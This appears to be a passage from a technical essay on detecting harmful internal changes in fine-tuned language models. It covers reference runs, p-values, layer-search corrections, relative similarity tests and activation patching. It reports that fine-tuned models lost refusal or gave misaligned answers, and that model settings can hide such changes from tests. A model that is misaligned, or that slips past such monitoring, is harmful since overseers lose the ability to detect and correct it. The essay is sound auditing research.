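The reference runs should match the suspect run in everything except the possibly harmful content. They should have the same number of examples, prompt format, answer length, training steps, learning rate and adapter rank. Kaplan's medical fine-tunes and the matched runs of Nghiem and colleagues meet this standard, since only the answers differ. Writing style is harder to match. For a second topic, finance, only the risky answers were public, so Kaplan had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone. A distance between the risky and prudent fine-tunes could partly come from the answers having different authors.

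One reference run isn't enough, because training is partly random. In Kaplan's tests, resampling the prompts changed the internal readings by only 1–3%, while changing the seed changed them by up to about 20%. Error bars based on prompts alone would make the readings look far too precise, and adding prompts wouldn't fix that. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. If the suspect model's training documents differ from the reference documents, the reference runs should also differ from one another in their documents. Otherwise the suspect could stand out only because its documents were new.

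Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal, so a researcher should test the behaviour of every reference run. Cao and colleagues followed 40 adapter runs on harmless data, and 22 ended with weakened refusal. Such runs belong in the reference if the question is whether the suspect model differs from ordinarily fine-tuned models, but not if it is whether the suspect resembles models that still refuse. The runs that kept refusing can provide a stable reference. In those 18, the median strength of the harmfulness signal at the end of the template stayed at 0.83–0.85 of its original value throughout training.

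If the suspect were just another harmless run, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the runs by size of change. With R reference runs, of which k changed at least as much as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (R + 1)

With five reference runs, the p-value can't go below 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. With fewer than 19, a researcher can still report where the suspect ranks and how far it lies outside the usual range.

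An outside auditor who has only the suspect model and its base can train reference models on public data from the same domain, using several plausible recipes. Other people's fine-tunes of the same base can also serve as controls. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses controls in this way to decide whether one model derives from another, by testing whether the suspect's outputs agree with those of its supposed parent more often than with those of each control. But public fine-tunes rarely match the suspect's recipe, so an unusual distance could come from longer training or a higher rank. Such a distance would justify further investigation, but it would not be evidence of harm.

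### A procedure

1. Name the behaviour of concern and choose a test for it. An overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's harmful fine-tune lost only 2.6 points across seven traits combined, which was within the noise, but about 18 points on self-interest.
2. Build prompt groups. One group should call for the behaviour, and a control group should resemble it in length, topic and format. Rare triggers need far more prompts, or a method that examines the weights.
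3. Write down the layers, token position and normalisation before looking at any results, and set some prompts aside.
4. Compute a few measures that miss different things, such as the mean shift, the root-mean-square displacement and CKA, separately for each group.
5. Compare the suspect with the reference runs on each measure.
6. Correct for the number of layers and measures.
7. Repeat the comparison on the prompts set aside, then remove the detected difference and see whether the behaviour changes.

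Writing down the choices in advance matters because reasonable choices can give different answers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits, the groups of components behind a behaviour, doesn't survive defensible changes to the analysis. Confirming the result on new prompts also matters, because a result selected for being large is usually partly luck and normally shrinks somewhat when measured again. Kaplan chose to study self-interest because it had dropped so much in the preliminary run, then wrote new questions about it, on which the drop was 12 points instead of 18.

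If the procedure finds no change, the researcher should report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. Halving this smallest detectable change takes four times as many independent questions.

### Searching many layers

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *Dead Salmons* reproduces the mistake with a BERT network that was randomly initialised and had learned nothing. Across its layers and principal components, several correlations with the sentiment of film reviews looked statistically significant.

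A search for the most changed layer carries the same risk. If each of 32 independent layers had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the actual figure is lower but hard to calculate. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 32. Meeting that stricter threshold by ranking a result against reference runs would require at least 639 reference runs.

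Using the largest statistic across layers avoids the need for extra reference runs. The researcher takes the largest value for the suspect and for each reference run, which may come from a different layer in each. The suspect's largest value has to stand out among the reference runs' largest values. Because every run gets the same search across layers, 19 reference runs are enough again.

Gröger and colleagues apply the same idea to tests that shuffle prompts. In simulations with unrelated models, the highest CKA between any two layers rose as the models grew from 2 layers to 128. Correcting each pair of layers separately didn't remove the increase, but correcting the maximum did. Each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once to preserve the correlations between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same scheme. In a pair-swap test of a fine-tuned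 model, each prompt's swap should likewise apply to every layer, and paraphrases of one question should swap together.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 32-layer chat model on customer-support conversations and worries that the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. It trains 19 matched reference models on conversations it has already checked. At four layers chosen in advance, it subtracts the mean shift on harmless prompts from the mean shift on harmful ones, then divides the length of the difference by the distance between the base model's averages for the two groups.

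| Layer | Reference mean | Reference standard deviation | Suspect | Suspect's distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The suspect changed most at layer 32, but harmless fine-tunes also change a lot there. Its change at layer 16 is more unusual, at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the reference runs. The company then scores each of the 19 reference runs in the same way, against the other 18 and the suspect. If none of them scores above 2.9 at any layer, the suspect ranks first of 20, so p = 1/20 = 0.05.

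Suppose the suspect's highest score had been 2.2, and no reference run had scored that high at layer 16. Testing that layer alone would still have given p = 0.05. But if three reference runs had scored at least 2.2 at some other layer, the corrected p-value would have been 4/20, or 0.20.

### Closer to which reference?

Ranking runs by the size of the change doesn't show whether the suspect model changed in the same way as a harmful one. In the matched Llama runs, training on safe answers caused nearly as much drift as training on reckless ones. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, which also took the direction of the change into account, predicted only 21% as much misalignment from the safe answers as from the reckless ones.

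A relative similarity test uses a harmful reference as well as a harmless one and asks which of them the suspect resembles more. *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (2015) introduced a version based on MMD. Applied to activations, its statistic is proportional to

d = ½ [MMD²(suspect, harmful) − MMD²(suspect, harmless)]

A positive value means the suspect is closer to the harmless reference. The older test requires the researcher to state in advance which reference is closer, but the answer can change with the kernel, for example with the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. A researcher who states the hypothesis first and then looks for a good kernel will tend to find one that supports it.

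Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, choose the hypothesis and the kernel together. The anchor is the distribution in question, here the suspect's activations. The method searches half of the data for the kernel that puts d furthest from zero in either direction, and takes the sign of d as the hypothesis. It then tests that hypothesis on the other half, using random reweighting of the data to set the threshold.

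The method was checked on mixtures of real and generated images, where the right answer was known. It worked whichever type made up most of the mixture, and it raised false alarms about 5% of the time when the shares were equal. With photographs, it detected the difference 31% of the time with samples of 20 images and 97% of the time with samples of 160. These checks did not include model activations. A shared probe set would break the test's assumption of independent samples, but the test should still work because the estimate never compares two activations from the same prompt and the reweighting treats each prompt as a unit.

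The bigger problem is that a model can be closer to the harmless reference than to the harmful one and still have part of the harmful shift. Suppose the harmless reference has a mean shift of (1, 0), the harmful one (1, 1) and the suspect (1, 0.3). With a linear kernel, the suspect's squared distance is 0.09 from the harmless reference and 0.49 from the harmful one. The test would place it with the harmless reference, although it has 30% of the harmful shift. A test on the power-seeking reading alone would make this mistake with Kaplan's Qwen model trained on 25% harmful answers. The result also applies only to the two reference runs in the test, so a researcher should repeat the test with reference runs from other seeds.

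### Planting a known change

A planted change is an edit whose size and location the researcher knows. For example, they can take a reference model, add a vector of known length at layer 16 on harmful prompts only, and run the full procedure. Repeating this with vectors of different lengths shows the smallest shift the procedure reliably flags.

Planting a vector at layer 16 also tests whether the procedure finds the right layer. The residual stream carries the vector to later layers, so total displacement may peak near the output. A good localisation method should show no added change before layer 16 and a jump at that layer.

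*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trains adapters in only the early, middle or late layers, with the same rank in each adapted layer and the rest of the model frozen. Models like these would be a harder test of localisation than a single added vector, because real training spreads its effects more widely. Kaplan's series of harmful shares tests whether a measure tracks the size of a change, since a measure of harmful change should rise with the share. It should also ignore harmless content, which Parekh checked by planting a legal persona and random tokens at the same rates as harmful advice.

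Passing such a check shows that a procedure can detect the kind of change that was planted, but accidental changes may be harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends building test models with as much unrelated data mixed in as possible, as long as the models still learn the intended behaviour.

### Does the difference cause the behaviour?

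Even a change that passes all these checks may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Fine-tuning can both alter the format of a model's answers and weaken its refusal. The format change might account for most of the distance, which would then correlate with lost refusal without causing it.

Patching can test whether a difference in activations causes a behaviour, by copying all or part of the activations from one model into the other on the same input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer's activations at a time and measures how much this changes the model's preference for a good answer over a bad one. If copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour, the fine-tuned model relied on the difference. If copying in the other direction produces the behaviour, the difference is sufficient for it.

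*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows why this step is necessary. The study had singled out one plane of the fine-tuned activations as a meaningful feature, but copying it into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a few directions in which the two models differed raised it to as much as 73.0%. Copying sixteen such directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

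Loos and Eberle patched the cache of earlier tokens between base and fine-tuned models, in both directions, for 12 behaviours in three models. With the cache from a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, the base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the unpatched base. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly didn't transfer. Patching in only one direction would have missed that step-by-step reasoning in Llama both transferred to the base model and remained in the fine-tuned model without its own cache.

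Patching can also mislead. *Dead Salmons* points out that removing a component may have no effect because another pathway compensates for it. Zhou notes that patching can create activations the model would never produce, or open pathways that are normally dormant. It can also break the model. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, 17–41% of patched answers collapsed into repetition, so a fall in harmful answers means little unless the patched answers are still coherent. A useful control is to patch unrelated directions by the same amount. In the invented example, suppose the suspect complied with 24% of harmful requests. If restoring the unusual component at layer 16 cut this to 8%, while restoring unrelated components cut it only to 23%, the company would have good evidence that the unusual component was a cause.

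*Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may be later than the layer whose weights changed. Patching therefore does not identify where the change began, nor does it show where to retrain. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) used patching to choose which blocks of Pythia-410M to adapt for school mathematics, but spreading the same number of trainable weights across all the blocks gave better predictions with every seed.

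### Why not just test the behaviour?

Measuring internal changes this way takes far more work than asking the model questions, and it requires access to the weights. It also still needs a behavioural test to show that a change matters. For a harm that a developer can name and elicit, behavioural testing should come first.

Behavioural tests also need careful statistics. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same eight questions don't count as independent. Model settings can also hide a change. In Kaplan's Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the self-interest gap with the harmless reference from 21 points to 5. Switching off the reasoning reveals such a change without access to the weights.

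The case for internal measurements is stronger when fine-tuning causes a change that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods of describing how models' outputs differ. Both correctly found that one fine-tuned model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but missed that it answered as if its users were female. Kocher and colleagues suggest comparing next-token scores as an intermediate option. This takes less work than internal measurements, and the scores can shift before the text visibly changes.

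Internal measurements can also miss changes, since they too depend on the choice of prompts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation of a model's internals is complete or will generalise. For now, an unusual distance is most useful for deciding which behaviours to test more thoroughly.
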